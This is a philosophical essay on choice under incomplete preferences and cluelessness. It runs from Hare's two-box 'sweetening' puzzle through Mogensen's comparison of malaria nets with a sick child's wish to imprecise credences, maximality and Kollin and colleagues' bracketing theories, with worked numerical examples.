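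The man would much prefer a suit with the casual voucher to any other result, because he would then have clothes for work and for home. Only the left-hand box can contain both, so he should take it. Yet if he considers each item separately, both boxes give him the same chance of a suit and of each voucher, and the only difference is the dollar in the right-hand box.

The example shows that we can't count the parts of an outcome as separate reasons when they affect each other's value, as heat and rain do for a runner. But it doesn't undermine the argument from prospects, because the prospects of these boxes differ. One offers an even chance of the best combination, and the other offers none. In Hare's puzzle, by contrast, the dollar improves whichever prize comes with it.

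Schoenfield questions the claim that the chooser has no reason to take the left-hand box. The chooser might take it to get whatever is inside, which is not a reason to take the right-hand box. This is true, but the chooser has a matching reason to take the right-hand box, so the dispute depends on how the two reasons compare. If they balance exactly, the dollar is enough to settle the choice, but it need not be if they are as hard to rank as the prizes themselves.

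### Why the boxes might balance exactly

*Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson, 2025), the most recent defence of taking the dollar, argues that the boxes would balance exactly if the dollar were removed. The argument needs a third outcome that is worse than both prizes in every respect, such as getting nothing. It uses four gambles over three equally likely states of the world.

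| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | holiday | lessons | nothing |
| Gamble 2 | nothing | lessons | holiday |
| Gamble 3 | lessons | nothing | holiday |
| Gamble 4 | lessons | holiday | nothing |

Gambles 1 and 2 differ only in whether the holiday comes in state 1 or state 3. The states are equally likely, so the chooser should be indifferent between them. The same is true of gambles 2 and 3, which differ only in when the lessons come, and of gambles 3 and 4, which differ only in when the holiday comes. She should therefore be indifferent between gambles 1 and 4. Both give her nothing in state 3, so she can ignore that state. In the other two states, gamble 1 gives her the holiday in state 1 and the lessons in state 2, and gamble 4 gives her the reverse. This is the choice between Hare's two boxes without the dollar. If she is indifferent between those, she should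 take the box with the dollar.

None of these steps compares the holiday with the lessons directly. They do assume that indifference between gambles is transitive, and they assume the Sure-Thing Principle, which says that we can ignore states in which two gambles have the same outcome. Anyone who thinks the dollar is optional has to reject one of these assumptions or hold that it matters which of two equally likely states brings a prize when the other brings nothing.

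Doody (2019), in *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity*, argues that any plausible theory which forbids people with indeterminate preferences to prefer one option to another that never does worse will violate transitivity of preference. Transitivity is the rule that someone who prefers one thing to a second, and the second to a third, should prefer the first to the third. Violating it exposes people to money pumps, series of trades that they accept one by one but that leave them poorer overall. Indeterminate preferences already carry some risk of this, since someone might swap the holiday for the lessons, pay ten cents to have a dollar added to the lessons, swap them back for the plain holiday, and begin again. But they could rationally have refused to swap, and Doody considers the money pump for intransitive preferences the more serious problem.

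A stronger version of Competitiveness leads to circular preferences. Bales and colleagues find it plausible that an option is required if it is never worse than the alternative and sometimes better. Francis and Gustafsson apply this idea to three gambles, again over three equally likely states.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble X | holiday + $1 | lessons | holiday |
| Gamble Y | holiday | holiday + $1 | lessons |
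| Gamble Z | lessons | holiday | holiday + $1 |

X is better than Y in state 1, and the chooser has no preference between their outcomes in the other states, so she would have to prefer X to Y. By the same reasoning, she would have to prefer Y to Z and Z to X. Doody rejects the stronger principle on these grounds too, but keeps a weaker one that only permits such choices. Hedden finds the same fault in a principle about benefits to different people.

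### What concern for results requires

This objection does not refute Competitiveness or LINK, but neither can be justified by a general rule of deferring to what one would prefer with full information. As Francis and Gustafsson point out, someone deciding whether to bet on heads, on tails or not at all knows that full information would make her prefer one of the bets to not betting. But betting may still be irrational. Jill, the physician with three drugs, is in much the same position, since full information would make her prefer one of the risky drugs to the safe one. LINK does not apply to these cases because it requires the agent to be certain that neither option will turn out better.

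Schoenfield's underlying reason for LINK is that results are what matter. Francis and Gustafsson agree, but think this favours taking the dollar. They imagine someone who can't rank being a lawyer, which pays better, against being a poet, which is more fulfilling. One gamble makes this person a lawyer if a coin lands heads and a poet if it lands tails. The other reverses the careers and adds a dollar to the salary. If law pays $100,000 and poetry $30,000, the average salary is $65,000 in the first gamble and $65,001 in the second. The chance of fulfilling work is the same in both. The second gamble is therefore better for pay and no worse for fulfilment, the only two things this person cares about.

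This seems a good answer to the comparison with kale and spinach. The patient gains nothing by choosing spinach, whereas the chooser gains a dollar, although taking it also changes which prize she gets.

Doody describes a case that is harder for prospectism to handle, restated here with Hare's boxes. The chooser can take the right-hand box with 85 cents instead of the dollar, or she can roll a die. If it lands on six, she gets the left-hand box and no money. Otherwise she gets the right-hand box with the dollar. She never likes the result of rolling less than the alternative, and five times out of six she likes it more. But each option offers an even chance of each prize, and a certain 85 cents is worth more than a five-in-six chance of a dollar, which averages about 83 cents. Under prospectism, she therefore must not roll, even though rolling will probably turn out better.

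That is an uncomfortable verdict, but it depends on the same disputed point as the original puzzle, which is whether the 85 cents she loses on a six counts when the prizes also change places. If it counts, rolling loses her about 14.2 cents on average (a sixth of 85) and gains her 12.5 cents (five sixths of 15). If it doesn't, only the gain counts. The case makes prospectism harder to believe, but it gives no separate reason to ignore the money. Francis and Gustafsson's four gambles do give a reason to count it, so the argument for taking the dollar is stronger, at least for someone who accepts transitivity and the Sure-Thing Principle.

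### Two people and two careers

Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, use a two-person version to argue that no comparisons are indeterminate. Suppose an artist's life and a banker's life can't be ranked. In one lottery, a coin toss decides which of two people becomes the artist and which the banker. In the other, the toss decides whether both become artists or both become bankers, and the artists' lives are slightly better than in the first lottery. Each person has better prospects in the second lottery, so it seems better overall. Yet if the two lives can't be ranked, then one artist and one banker can't be ranked against two artists or two bankers, so no possible outcome of the second lottery is better than any outcome of the first.

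In Hare's puzzle, one box might hold a holiday with a dollar, which is better than the plain holiday that the other box might hold. Here there is no such pair of outcomes. Someone who believes in unrankable lives must therefore either deny that a lottery is better if it gives everyone better prospects, or reject Negative Dominance, the principle that one lottery can be better than another only if some outcome of the first is better than some outcome of the second. Tarsney and colleagues think that believers in unrankable lives would do best to reject Negative Dominance, but deferentialists can't, because their view implies it.

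There are other grounds for doubting Negative Dominance. Lederman shows that when preferences are incomplete, it conflicts with the Independence axiom, a standard assumption about choice under risk. Francis and Gustafsson offer a counterexample. A worker can choose between a fixed offer of $160,000 with 35 days of vacation and a gamble with equal chances of $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days. The gamble averages $150,000 and 30 days, so the fixed offer is better on average in both respects. Someone could reasonably prefer the fixed offer to the gamble without preferring it to either package in the gamble.

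### From the boxes to real choices

The pedestrian's decision to help the old lady across the road changes who is born. Tarsney and colleagues note that some philosophers think two outcomes are incomparable whenever somebody exists in one but not in the other. If so, the futures that follow from helping and from walking on may be impossible to rank. The cancelling argument still works for someone who judges acts by their prospects. On every acceptable value function, each possible future is equally likely after either act, so the crossing still counts in favour of helping.

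Deferentialism has a more troubling implication. If the pedestrian were certain that neither future would be better, it would permit her to walk on, or even to trip the old lady up. In practice she could hardly be certain, and Schoenfield's principle is much less permissive without certainty. As long as the chooser thinks the prizes may be equal, or that one may be better, Schoenfield accepts that, on a plausible theory, she should take the dollar. Real prizes are often hard to rank rather than impossible to rank, so the two sides will usually agree when the chances are equal.

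But real chances are seldom known to be equal. Let p be the probability that the holiday is in the right-hand box, and let h and l be the values of the holiday and the lessons on some acceptable function. Then

expected advantage of the right-hand box = 0.1 + (2p − 1) × (h − l).

With a fair coin, p is 0.5, so the second term is zero and the advantage is 0.1 on every function. If h − l can be anything from −4 to 4, depending on the function, the right-hand box has the advantage on all of them only if p lies between 0.4875 and 0.5125. Bales and colleagues imagine using a die instead, giving the right-hand box a one-in-six chance of containing one prize and a five-in-six chance of containing the other. Prospectism then permits either box. In the single-box game, she should take the dollar whatever the odds, and Bales and colleagues count this difference against Hare's analogy between the games.

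Now suppose the coin is bent and the chooser doesn't know which way. She can no longer rely on the premise that both boxes offer the same chances of the same prizes. If she knows nothing else about the coin, she may be able to restore the premise with the principle of indifference, by treating a bias towards heads as exactly as likely as an equal bias towards tails. But she may have some evidence that doesn't support any single value of p. Perhaps she can say only that p lies between 0.3 and 0.7, which is an imprecise credence. The expected advantage of the right-hand box then lies between −1.5 and +1.7.

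The dollar is still worth 0.1, and she can still name a reason for taking the right-hand box and none for taking the left. But even by the prospectist's standard, she may now take either box.

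## Malaria nets or a sick child's wish: long-run effects with evidence on both sides

The chooser with the bent coin could give only a range of probabilities, but all she had at stake was a holiday and some piano lessons. In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) argues that people who give to charity are in a similar position with far more at stake. One charity in his example, the Make-A-Wish Foundation, grants wishes to critically ill children. After finishing treatment for leukaemia in 2013, a boy called Miles Scott spent a day in San Francisco as "Batkid", helping an actor dressed as Batman to foil a bank robbery. His day cost about $105,000, compared with about $7,500 for the average wish.

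The other charity, the Against Malaria Foundation, pays for insecticide-treated bed nets at about $4.50 each. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2018 that the foundation saved the life of a child under five for roughly every $4,500 it spent. *Johan & Alice's Wedding*, a 2025 fundraising page from the foundation, gives figures of about $5 a net and $5,500 a life.

For the price of an average wish, a donor could expect to save at least one child's life, and this is a strong identified reason to choose the nets. Peter Singer relies on it when he says that effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with what they give, know that saving a life is better than making a wish come true. Mogensen replies that this holds only if all else is equal. Saving a life also has long-run effects, and unlike in the case of the old lady, the donor has some evidence about them, but some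 of it favours saving the life and some counts against it.

### Does saving children make a population larger, and would that be good?

Saving children's lives adds people to a population, but it may also reduce births, because parents who expect their children to survive need fewer births to be sure of support in old age. The Gates Foundation holds that preventing child deaths now will make the population smaller. Mogensen cites many studies in which a fall in births offsets the lives saved, and others in which births fall by less than one for each death averted. The studies use different methods with different weaknesses, so he finds it hard to draw a firm conclusion.

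Even if we knew that the nets would increase the population, we would have to decide whether that was good. More people put more strain on the natural world, and a British parliamentary group warned in 2007 that population growth was making development goals difficult or impossible to achieve in the poorest countries. But larger populations have historically produced more technical innovation, and Ester Boserup argued that temporary overpopulation in Europe drove improvements in food production that allowed the land to support more people. We would also have to decide whether it is good in itself for additional people to live worthwhile lives, a question that no study can answer.

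The nets may have political effects too. Greaves mentions Emily Clough's worry that when foreign donors pay for health services, governments may provide less and their citizens may demand less of them.

Any of these effects could outweigh one child's life, because each might slightly change the probability of human extinction. Mogensen cites Nick Bostrom's estimate that reducing this probability by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. At that rate, a donor who saved one life but raised the probability of extinction by one in ten thousand trillion would have done no good overall.

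### Why the arguments do not cancel

Greaves calls cluelessness about a choice between two acts complex when we have some reasons to think that the unforeseeable effects of one would tend to be substantially better than those of the other, some reasons to think the opposite, and no clear way to weigh the two sets of reasons against each other.

The cancelling argument worked in the old lady's case because each story about a remote effect had an equally plausible counterpart, which the arguments about population lack. The claim that larger populations are more inventive is not a mirror image of the claim that they use up their resources, and evidence for one is little help in judging the strength of the other. Having arguments on both sides is not enough to make the case symmetrical, because, as Greaves points out, no remotely plausible principle requires us to give a claim a probability of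 one half whenever the arguments about it are inconclusive.

The long-run effects cancel in expectation only if the possible gains and losses match in both probability and size, and the donor has no evidence that they match in either. Suppose a larger population was equally likely to be good or bad, but the good would be worth 100 and the bad −130. The expected value would then be −15.

### Imprecise credences and maximality

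Greaves explores the suggestion that when the evidence does not favour one probability over others, a rational person should not settle on one. That person's credence, or degree of belief, is then imprecise, and we can represent it with a set of probability functions instead of a single number. Each function reflects one way of weighing the evidence that the evidence does not rule out. In the case of the two boxes, a set of value functions represented a chooser who could not rank the prizes. Here the donor may know exactly how good each outcome would be, but not how likely it is.

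As early as 1854, George Boole wrote that it would be "unphilosophical" to suppose that we can measure the strength of an expectation by any numerical standard (quoted in Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, *Bracketing Cluelessness*, 2025).

Someone with an imprecise credence cannot simply maximise expected value, because one option may have the higher expected value on some functions and the lower on others. Mogensen proposes a rule called maximality, which says that an option is permissible unless some other option is better on every probability function in the set. If V(A, P) is the expected value of option A according to function P, then

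A is better than B if and only if V(A, P) > V(B, P) for every P in the set.

If A is better on some functions and B on others, the comparison is indeterminate, as it was between the holiday and the lessons. Mogensen likes the rule because it yields no preference where the agent's beliefs support none. He admits it has faults but thinks the alternatives do too. He rejects one alternative, choosing the option whose lowest expected value is highest, because it requires people to act as if the most pessimistic estimate were correct.

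### Working through the donation

Kollin and colleagues assign numerical values to the outcomes in Mogensen's case. They consider three parties: the child the nets would save from malaria, the child whose wish the other charity would grant, and future people. Each cell of the table gives an outcome's value for each of these parties, in that order.

| | Resources run out | Resources last |
|---|---|---|
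| Give to the nets | 10, 0, −100 | 10, 0, 50 |
| Give to the wish | 0, 1, −100 | 0, 1, 50 |

If the donor pays for the wish, the probability that resources run out is 0.3. If she pays for the nets, it could be anything from 0.3 to 0.8, because a larger population might use up more. Let p be this second probability. Adding up the values for all three parties gives

nets = p × (10 − 100) + (1 − p) × (10 + 50) = 60 − 150p,

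wish = 0.3 × (1 − 100) + 0.7 × (1 + 50) = 6.

The total for the nets is 15 when p is 0.3 and −60 when p is 0.8. The total for the wish is 6, so the nets are better on some probability functions and worse on others, and maximality permits the donor to choose either.

The two totals are equal when p is 0.36, because the nets are better by 9 for the two children, and a rise of six percentage points in the probability of depletion makes future people worse off by 0.06 × 150 = 9. Both gifts would still be permissible if the range were 0.3 to 0.4 instead of 0.3 to 0.8, but if it were 0.3 to 0.35, the donor would have to choose the nets.

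Kollin and colleagues say that neither gift is determinately better for future people, but their numbers don't fit this claim. The nets don't make depletion less likely at any value of p in the paper's range, so the wish is at least as good for future people on every function. To represent evidence on both sides, the range has to extend below 0.3. If it went from 0.1 to 0.8, the total for the nets would lie between −60 and 45, and maximality would still permit either gift.

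The donor should compare the gifts on each function separately, not just check whether their ranges overlap. Suppose the probability of depletion could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6 if she pays for the wish, but she is sure that the nets would add exactly two percentage points to it. The total for the nets then lies between −33 and 27, and the total for the wish between −39 and 21. These ranges overlap almost completely, yet the nets are better by 6 on every function, so she must choose them. Not knowing how the future will go therefore doesn't by itself leave the choice open. The difficulty in Mogensen's case is that the donor doesn't know how much her gift would affect the future.

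Mogensen admits that he cannot prove the range must be wide enough to make both gifts permissible. Roger White formulated a simple principle, that the range should cover every objective chance the evidence leaves open, but James Joyce found a counterexample. Suppose somebody draws a coin at random from an urn in which, for each coin biased towards one side, there is another with an equal bias towards the other. The coin's chance of landing black side up could be almost anything, but you should clearly give it a probability of one half. Without a better principle, Mogensen appeals to the intuition that the evidence about the nets is too ambiguous to support a narrow range. He thinks this intuition is strong enough to place the burden of proof on those who reject it. *Brief notes on key limitations in Mogensen's Maximal* (2025) argues that he understates the uncertainty, a complaint that is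 relevant to considerations nobody has thought of.

Greaves is unsure whether "both are permissible" fully describes the donor's predicament. Buridan's ass starves because it cannot choose between two equally good options. A sensible person in its place would pick one and feel no discomfort, but many donors feel uneasy about complex cases. A stricter rule would permit an option only if no other option was better on any function, which would forbid both gifts. Greaves finds a third rule more promising, under which it is indeterminate whether either gift is permissible. This would explain the unease, because a donor who wanted to act permissibly could not tell whether she was doing so.

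### Three ways to weigh the long-run effects

Jesse Clifton, one of the authors of *Bracketing Cluelessness*, distinguishes three ways to combine the direct reasons with the reasons about long-run effects. Each starts from the additive model of weighing:

W(gift) = W(direct reasons) + W(long-run reasons).

The first is to make a best overall guess. The donor considers all the arguments about population, politics and resources, and decides whether the long-run effects of the nets are better or worse than those of the wish. Her judgment serves as an expected value, even if she does not write down a full calculation. If she settles on a 0.34 probability of depletion with the nets, the nets total 9 and she should choose them. At 0.38, the nets total 3 and she should pay for the wish.

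The second is to give the long-run reasons an imprecise weight, which leads to Mogensen's verdict. Clifton prefers this to a best guess but doubts that our reasons support even a definite range. The donor would have to defend the figures 0.3 and 0.8 in the donation table, but she may be able to say only that the long-run difference lies somewhere between a vague negative number and a vague positive one.

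The third option is to give the long-run reasons no weight. Clifton suggests this may be reasonable when a group of reasons point in different directions and we have no principled way of weighing them. By contrast, we know fairly well how to assess the evidence for the direct reasons. The donor would then compare 10 with 1 and choose the nets. Clifton is not fully convinced by this option but thinks it is not obviously irrational.

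Giving the long-run reasons zero weight is different from claiming that they cancel, although the donor chooses the nets in both cases. The two views lead to different choices if she learns of a new long-run effect that counts against the nets by 12, which is small compared with the 150 that separates the two possible futures. If she believed that the long-run reasons cancelled exactly, their total is now −12. This outweighs the nets' direct advantage of 9, so she should switch to the wish. If she had given the long-run reasons zero weight because she could not weigh them, the new reason does not make the group any easier to weigh. The group still gets zero weight, so she should still choose the nets.

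The attitude behind the third option is therefore insensitive to mild sweetening, like the chooser's attitude to the holiday and the lessons. The donor decides without any estimate of the expected long-run difference. This is different from believing that the expected difference is zero, because a belief that precise would have to change with each new piece of evidence.

In *Heuristics for clueless agents*, Thorstad and Mogensen (2020) distinguish whether an act is rational from whether the procedure for choosing it is rational. They argue that it can be rational to use a simple procedure that ignores long-run effects. This is a good defence for someone with little time to deliberate, but a weaker one for a donor who has already studied the arguments about population and wants to know whether she may disregard them.

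She may also wonder why the new reason belongs with the long-run reasons if she knows that it is worth exactly 12. If she can count it separately, the third option no longer keeps it from counting against the nets. The result of the third option therefore depends on how we group the effects. The formal theories of bracketing, which sort effects by the people they affect, have the same problem.

### Does maximality permit too much?

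Many people will object that maximality demands too little of donors. In *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, Vinding (2026) complains that a single probability function can stop a choice from being required, even if the choice is much better on all the others. Suppose a group of beings will be tortured for life unless you act, and the expected effect of acting ranges from preventing all of the torture to adding a nanosecond of it. Maximality permits you to do nothing, but it requires you to act as soon as a tiny piece of evidence raises the bottom of the range just above zero.

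*A note against the maximality rule* (2026) makes a related criticism, that only the most extreme probabilities matter under the rule. In its example, someone thinks a pause in AI development has a probability between 0.45 and 0.65 of reducing existential risk. Most of this range is above one half, which favours a pause, but maximality permits either supporting or opposing one, as it would if most of the range were below one half.

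The rule can also permit you to turn down a guaranteed profit. In a case from Adam Elga, which Mogensen discusses, you will be offered two bets on the same claim in succession. The first pays $15 if the claim is false and costs you $10 if it is true. The second pays $15 if the claim is true and costs you $10 if it is false. Taking both guarantees you $5. But if the probability of the claim could be anything from 0.1 to 0.8, the first bet has an expected value between −$5 and $12.50, and the second between −$7.50 and $10. Maximality permits you to refuse each of them. Mogensen notes that anyone who thinks it is irrational to refuse both must accept that a series of choices can be irrational even when each choice in it is rational.

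Vinding suggests that one option can be better than another to some degree even when different probability functions give different rankings. In the simplest version, this degree is the midpoint of the range of expected advantages divided by half the range's width. Suppose the nets have a direct advantage of 9, and their long-run effects could be anywhere from 75 worse to 75 better than those of the wish. The nets are then better to degree 9/75 = 0.12. Greater uncertainty about the future would reduce this figure but never to zero. This resembles the third answer in the station case, that the unidentified consequences only lower our confidence.

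But the nets win here only because the long-run range is symmetrical around zero, and in complex cases we have no grounds for assuming that. With the original figures from Kollin and colleagues, the midpoint for the nets is −22.5, so comparing midpoints favours the wish. If p ranged from 0.1 to 0.5, the midpoint would be 15, which would favour the nets. In the discussion of Vinding's essay, DiGiovanni similarly sees no reason to think that either end of the range is further from zero than the other. Vinding offers the midpoint only as an illustration and thinks that better measures may exist. The objection to abrupt changes is good, but a rule that changes gradually will help the donor only if she can say roughly where the range lies.

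Vinding's essay shared second place in a competition for critiques of cluelessness. Mogensen, Clifton and DiGiovanni judged the entries. Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results* that the entries did not significantly change the judges' minds.

Critics also ask whether maximality would permit giving to an imaginary For Malaria Foundation that spreads the disease. If we cannot tell whether saving children is better in the long run, we may be equally unable to tell whether killing them is worse. Defenders can reply that they use maximality here only to compare how much impartial good the options do, and that we have other reasons not to infect children, such as the duty not to harm people. This reply may satisfy someone who accepts such duties, but a strict consequentialist would still have to accept the conclusion or find another rule.

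Thorstad and Mogensen argued against imprecise credences partly on the grounds that the decision rules based on them are too permissive. Kollin and colleagues reply that we should not judge an account of belief by whether we like the choices it allows. They have a point, since a donor cannot learn how nets affect population growth from her preference for a clear verdict. But the objection still counts against maximality as a decision rule, because a person could have imprecise credences and use a different rule.

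### Is a best guess good enough?

Some people think the donor should not have an imprecise credence. Greaves describes a sceptic who holds that rationality requires exact probabilities, and that each of us can settle on some. The donor has to choose a charity, and if somebody insisted on a number for the probability of depletion, she could provide one. We seem to do something like this all the time. Greaves notes that choosing a degree course, having a child or giving up caffeine can also involve conflicting reasons that are hard to weigh, yet most people decide without much distress.

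The usual reply is that such a guess would be arbitrary. In the discussion of *Announcing cluelessness critiques competition* (2026), DiGiovanni says that anyone who chooses a precise credence picks it "over many others for no reason". Being able to name a number under pressure does not show that the donor's evidence supports it. She can also choose a charity without having an exact belief about the total consequences. She might choose the nets because she cares about the child in front of her, while admitting that she has no idea which gift is better overall.

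Skilled forecasters give precise probabilities for difficult political questions and do better than chance, which is good evidence that informed guesses can be worth having. A defender of best guesses might cite this record. But we can check those forecasts within months or years, and nobody has a track record of predicting how a donation will affect people centuries from now, so the donor would need to show that the same skill carries over.

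Someone might also try to avoid arbitrariness by weighting each probability function in the set and taking an average. Kollin and colleagues respond that it is close to incoherent to demand precise weights after admitting that precise probabilities are arbitrary. The donor would have to decide how much more plausible 0.4 is than 0.7, using the same evidence that did not settle the probability.

The ends of an imprecise range are arbitrary, as a best guess is, but the arbitrariness of a range often matters less. If the donor changes her range from 0.3–0.8 to 0.25–0.75, maximality still permits both gifts. But if she uses a best guess and changes it from 0.35 to 0.37, she has to switch from the nets to the wish.

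## The same donation, person by person: setting aside those whose interests are unclear

Clifton suggested that the donor might give the long-run reasons no weight, but the result depended on which effects she grouped together. Kollin and colleagues, including Clifton and DiGiovanni, group effects by the person affected. The donor asks how each person would fare under each gift, and sets aside those for whom she can't tell which gift is better. Kollin and colleagues call this bracketing and develop two versions of it.

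Both versions use the donor's set of probability functions, but apply it to one person or group at a time. A gift is better for someone if it is at least as good for them under every function and better under at least one.

### Two ways to bracket the donation

Take the donation table again, with a range of 0.1 to 0.8 for the probability that resources run out if the donor pays for the nets. The nets have these advantages over the wish:

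| | Advantage of the nets |
|---|---|
| Child at risk of malaria | 10 |
| Child hoping for a wish | −1 |
| Future people | −75 to 30 |

The total lies between −66 and 39, so maximality permits either gift.

Bottom-up bracketing starts with individuals. The donor sets aside everyone for whom the comparison is indeterminate and adds up the effects on everyone else. Here she sets aside future people, and the effects on the two children favour the nets by 10 − 1 = 9, so she should choose the nets.

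In top-down bracketing, the donor starts with groups whose combined comparison is determinate and which are not part of any larger such group. She should prefer a gift if it is at least as good for every one of these groups and better for at least one. Here the only such group is the two children, because adding future people to either or both of them makes the comparison indeterminate. The nets are again better by 9.

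With the paper's range of 0.3 to 0.8, neither theory requires the donor to choose the nets. The wish then counts as better for future people, by 0 to 75, so the donor can't set their interests aside. The bottom-up total is −66 to 9, which leaves the choice open. The top-down theory also leaves it open, because the two children together favour the nets, but future people and the child hoping for a wish together favour the wish.

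If the range starts at 0.29 instead of 0.3, the nets could be better for future people by up to 1.5. The comparison for them is then indeterminate, so the donor sets them aside and both theories require choosing the nets. It is strange that such a small change matters so much when future people could still lose 75. Vinding complained that maximality's verdicts change abruptly, and bracketing has the same problem.

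### Choosing what is worse in every state

Kollin and colleagues prefer the top-down theory because of a case involving three people and an uncertain event. The agent knows nothing about the event, so its probability p could be anything from 0 to 1. Each cell shows the welfare of persons 1, 2 and 3, in that order.

| | The event happens | It does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Option a | 1, 10, 0 | 1, 0, 10 |
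| Option b | 0, 0, 20 | 0, 20, 0 |

Whatever happens, option a produces a total of 11 and option b a total of 20. For person 1, however, a is better by 1. Person 2 can expect 10p from a and 20(1 − p) from b, so a is better for them only if p is above 2/3. Person 3 can expect 10(1 − p) from a and 20p from b, so a is better for them only if p is below 1/3. The comparisons for persons 2 and 3 are both indeterminate, so the bottom-up theory sets those comparisons aside and recommends a because it is better for person 1.

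This violates statewise dominance, the principle that an option is better if it has a higher total in every state. The top-down theory avoids the mistake. The three people together form a determinate group because the uncertainties about persons 2 and 3 offset each other. The advantage of b is 20 − 30p for person 2 and 30p − 10 for person 3, which always adds up to 10. For the whole group, b is better by 9, so the theory recommends b.

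Using the bottom-up theory only when the comparison of totals is indeterminate does not fully repair it. The paper adds a fourth person, whose prospects are so unclear that the total becomes indeterminate. The restricted theory then recommends a again, even though persons 2 and 3 together still gain 10 from b and person 1 still loses only 1.

The top-down theory has a peculiarity of its own, which appears if we instead add a fourth person who, like person 1, gets 1 from a and nothing from b. An official responsible only for persons 1 and 2 would choose a, since the comparison is determinate only for person 1. An official responsible only for persons 3 and 4 would also choose a, since the comparison is determinate only for person 4. Yet someone responsible for all four would choose b, which is better by 20 to 12. Kollin and colleagues reply that persons 2 and 3 create a strong reason for b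 only when the agent considers them together. This explanation is good because each official considers only one of them and leaves out the person whose gains would offset the other's losses.

### Hedden's objection

Hedden (2024), in *Parity and Pareto*, distinguishes Strong Pareto from Super-Strong Pareto. According to Strong Pareto, an option is better overall if it is better for at least one person and at least as good for everyone else. Super-Strong Pareto replaces "at least as good" with "not worse". The two principles are equivalent if the options can always be ranked for each person. But when the comparison is indeterminate, an option can be "not worse" for someone without being at least as good for them.

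Unlike the top-down theory, the bottom-up theory satisfies Super-Strong Pareto. In the three-person case, a is better for person 1 and not worse for persons 2 and 3, so Super-Strong Pareto favours a, although b has a higher total in every state. The principle does not apply directly in the donation case, because the nets are worse for the child hoping for a wish. It would apply if the alternative to the nets were burning the money and the effects on everyone else were unclear.

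Hedden thinks Super-Strong Pareto is false because, like the stronger version of Competitiveness, it leads to cycles. He also denies that it follows from the ordinary idea of weighing reasons. If the comparison for one person is indeterminate, the reasons that person gives us for each option do not exactly balance, so a further reason from somebody else need not decide the choice. As Hedden puts it, "there was no tie to be broken." Schoenfield had a similar reason for denying that the dollar must settle the choice between two boxes.

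Applied to the donation, the dispute is over what to add to the children's 9:

unclear interests as a range: 9 + (−75 to 30) = −66 to 39,

unclear interests as nothing: 9 + 0 = 9.

Kollin and colleagues reply that Hedden's argument begs the question, because there is no model of weighing reasons that everyone accepts. According to the bottom-up theory, a person for whom the comparison is indeterminate gives us no reason either way. The philosopher Katie Steele reaches a similar conclusion about such arguments, which she takes to hold at least until someone offers a more compelling principle.

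They are right that there are several models. The usual one is a pair of scales, with the reasons for an act in one pan and the reasons against it in the other. Tucker (2021), in *Weighing Reasons Against*, points out that this model assumes a reason can help make an act permissible only to the extent that it also helps make not doing it impermissible. If we reject that assumption, future people's unclear interests might make it permissible to choose the wish without ever requiring it. But the donor could then choose either gift, which was Mogensen's verdict, so this alternative does not help bracketing. Hedden's objection needs only the claim that unclear reasons differ from evenly balanced ones.

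Bracketing needs a model in which unclear reasons weigh nothing, and the three-person case is a good test of that model. Kollin and colleagues say that persons 2 and 3 together give us a reason worth 10 to choose b. It is hard to see how they can if neither gives us any reason individually. Kollin and colleagues' reply to Hedden therefore suits the bottom-up theory, which they reject, better than the top-down theory they accept.

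A top-down theorist should say instead that unclear interests have weight, but the agent should disregard that weight unless it helps produce a definite comparison. This is a coherent rule for making choices, but it does not explain why the donor may disregard something that has weight. The paper's main argument for doing so is that the results match common sense in cases like the donation.

### Three options in a circle

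Both kinds of bracketing can produce the cycles that trouble Hedden. The paper's example has two people, three options and another event whose probability could be anything from 0 to 1.

| | The event happens | It does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Option x | 2, 2 | 2, 10 |
| Option y | 1, 20 | 1, 2 |
| Option z | 0, 10 | 0, 20 |

Subtracting expected values gives the following comparisons:

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Both |
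|---|---|---|---|
| x minus y | 1 | −18 to 8 | −17 to 9 |
| y minus z | 1 | −18 to 10 | −17 to 11 |
| z minus x | −2 | 8 to 10 | 6 to 8 |

When the agent compares x with y, she has to set aside person 2, so she ranks x above y because person 1 prefers it. She ranks y above z for the same reason. But z is definitely better than x for person 2, so she counts both people in that comparison and ranks z above x. Her rankings therefore form a cycle.

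Many philosophers hold that the meaning of "better than" rules out circular rankings. Kollin and colleagues answer that bracketing can rank options by how choiceworthy they are, rather than by how good they are. Ranking x above y then means only that the agent should choose x if those are her two options.

If all three options are available, each of them loses to another. The paper therefore proposes that an option is impermissible only if some other option beats it and everything it beats. None of the three fails this test, so the agent may choose any of them. This result is odd for the top-down theory, which the paper recommends because it never contradicts a definite comparison of totals. Here the theory lets the agent choose x even though z's expected total is higher by at least 6 on every probability function.

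The remaining objection concerns sequences of choices. Suppose the agent has x. Someone first offers to replace it with x−, which is slightly worse for both people. If she refuses, she can swap x for y, and if she refuses that too, she can swap x for z. Reasoning backwards, she sees that she would accept z at the last stage. The second stage is therefore a choice between y and z, and she would take y. That makes the first stage a choice between x− and y. Since x− beats y for the same reason that x does, she accepts x−. This leaves both people worse off than if she had kept x by refusing every offer.

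The proposed solution adapts "wise choice", Wlodek Rabinowicz's theory of sequential decisions. Before bracketing, the agent discards each plan that has a definitely lower total than another plan she could carry out. She discards the plans that end in x or x−, because the plan that ends in z is better than both. That leaves y and z, and bracketing favours y for the sake of person 1, so she refuses the first offer and accepts the second. She can never follow a plan that gives away value for nothing, because she discards such plans at the start.

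At the first stage, this means refusing x− to get y, although bracketing would favour x− if they were the only two options. The paper accepts this on the grounds that definite comparisons of totals should take priority over bracketing. If so, it seems natural to give them the same priority in a single choice among x, y and z. The agent would then discard x and choose y, which removes the odd permission to choose x.

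This reply is less useful to a defender of the bottom-up theory who denies that totals have priority. Even for the top-down theory, Kollin and colleagues are not confident that they have found the best version. They suspect their version may sometimes fail to recommend gathering information that would let the agent include more people in the comparison.

### Regrouping the effects

DiGiovanni raised a different objection to Clifton's informal version of bracketing. The donor might say that she is confident the nets will save lives and has no idea about their other effects. But she might equally say she is confident that the donation may raise the risk of extinction, and so make a future with an astronomical number of happy lives less likely. If she has no idea about the remaining effects, which now include the lives saved, then by the same reasoning she should not donate.

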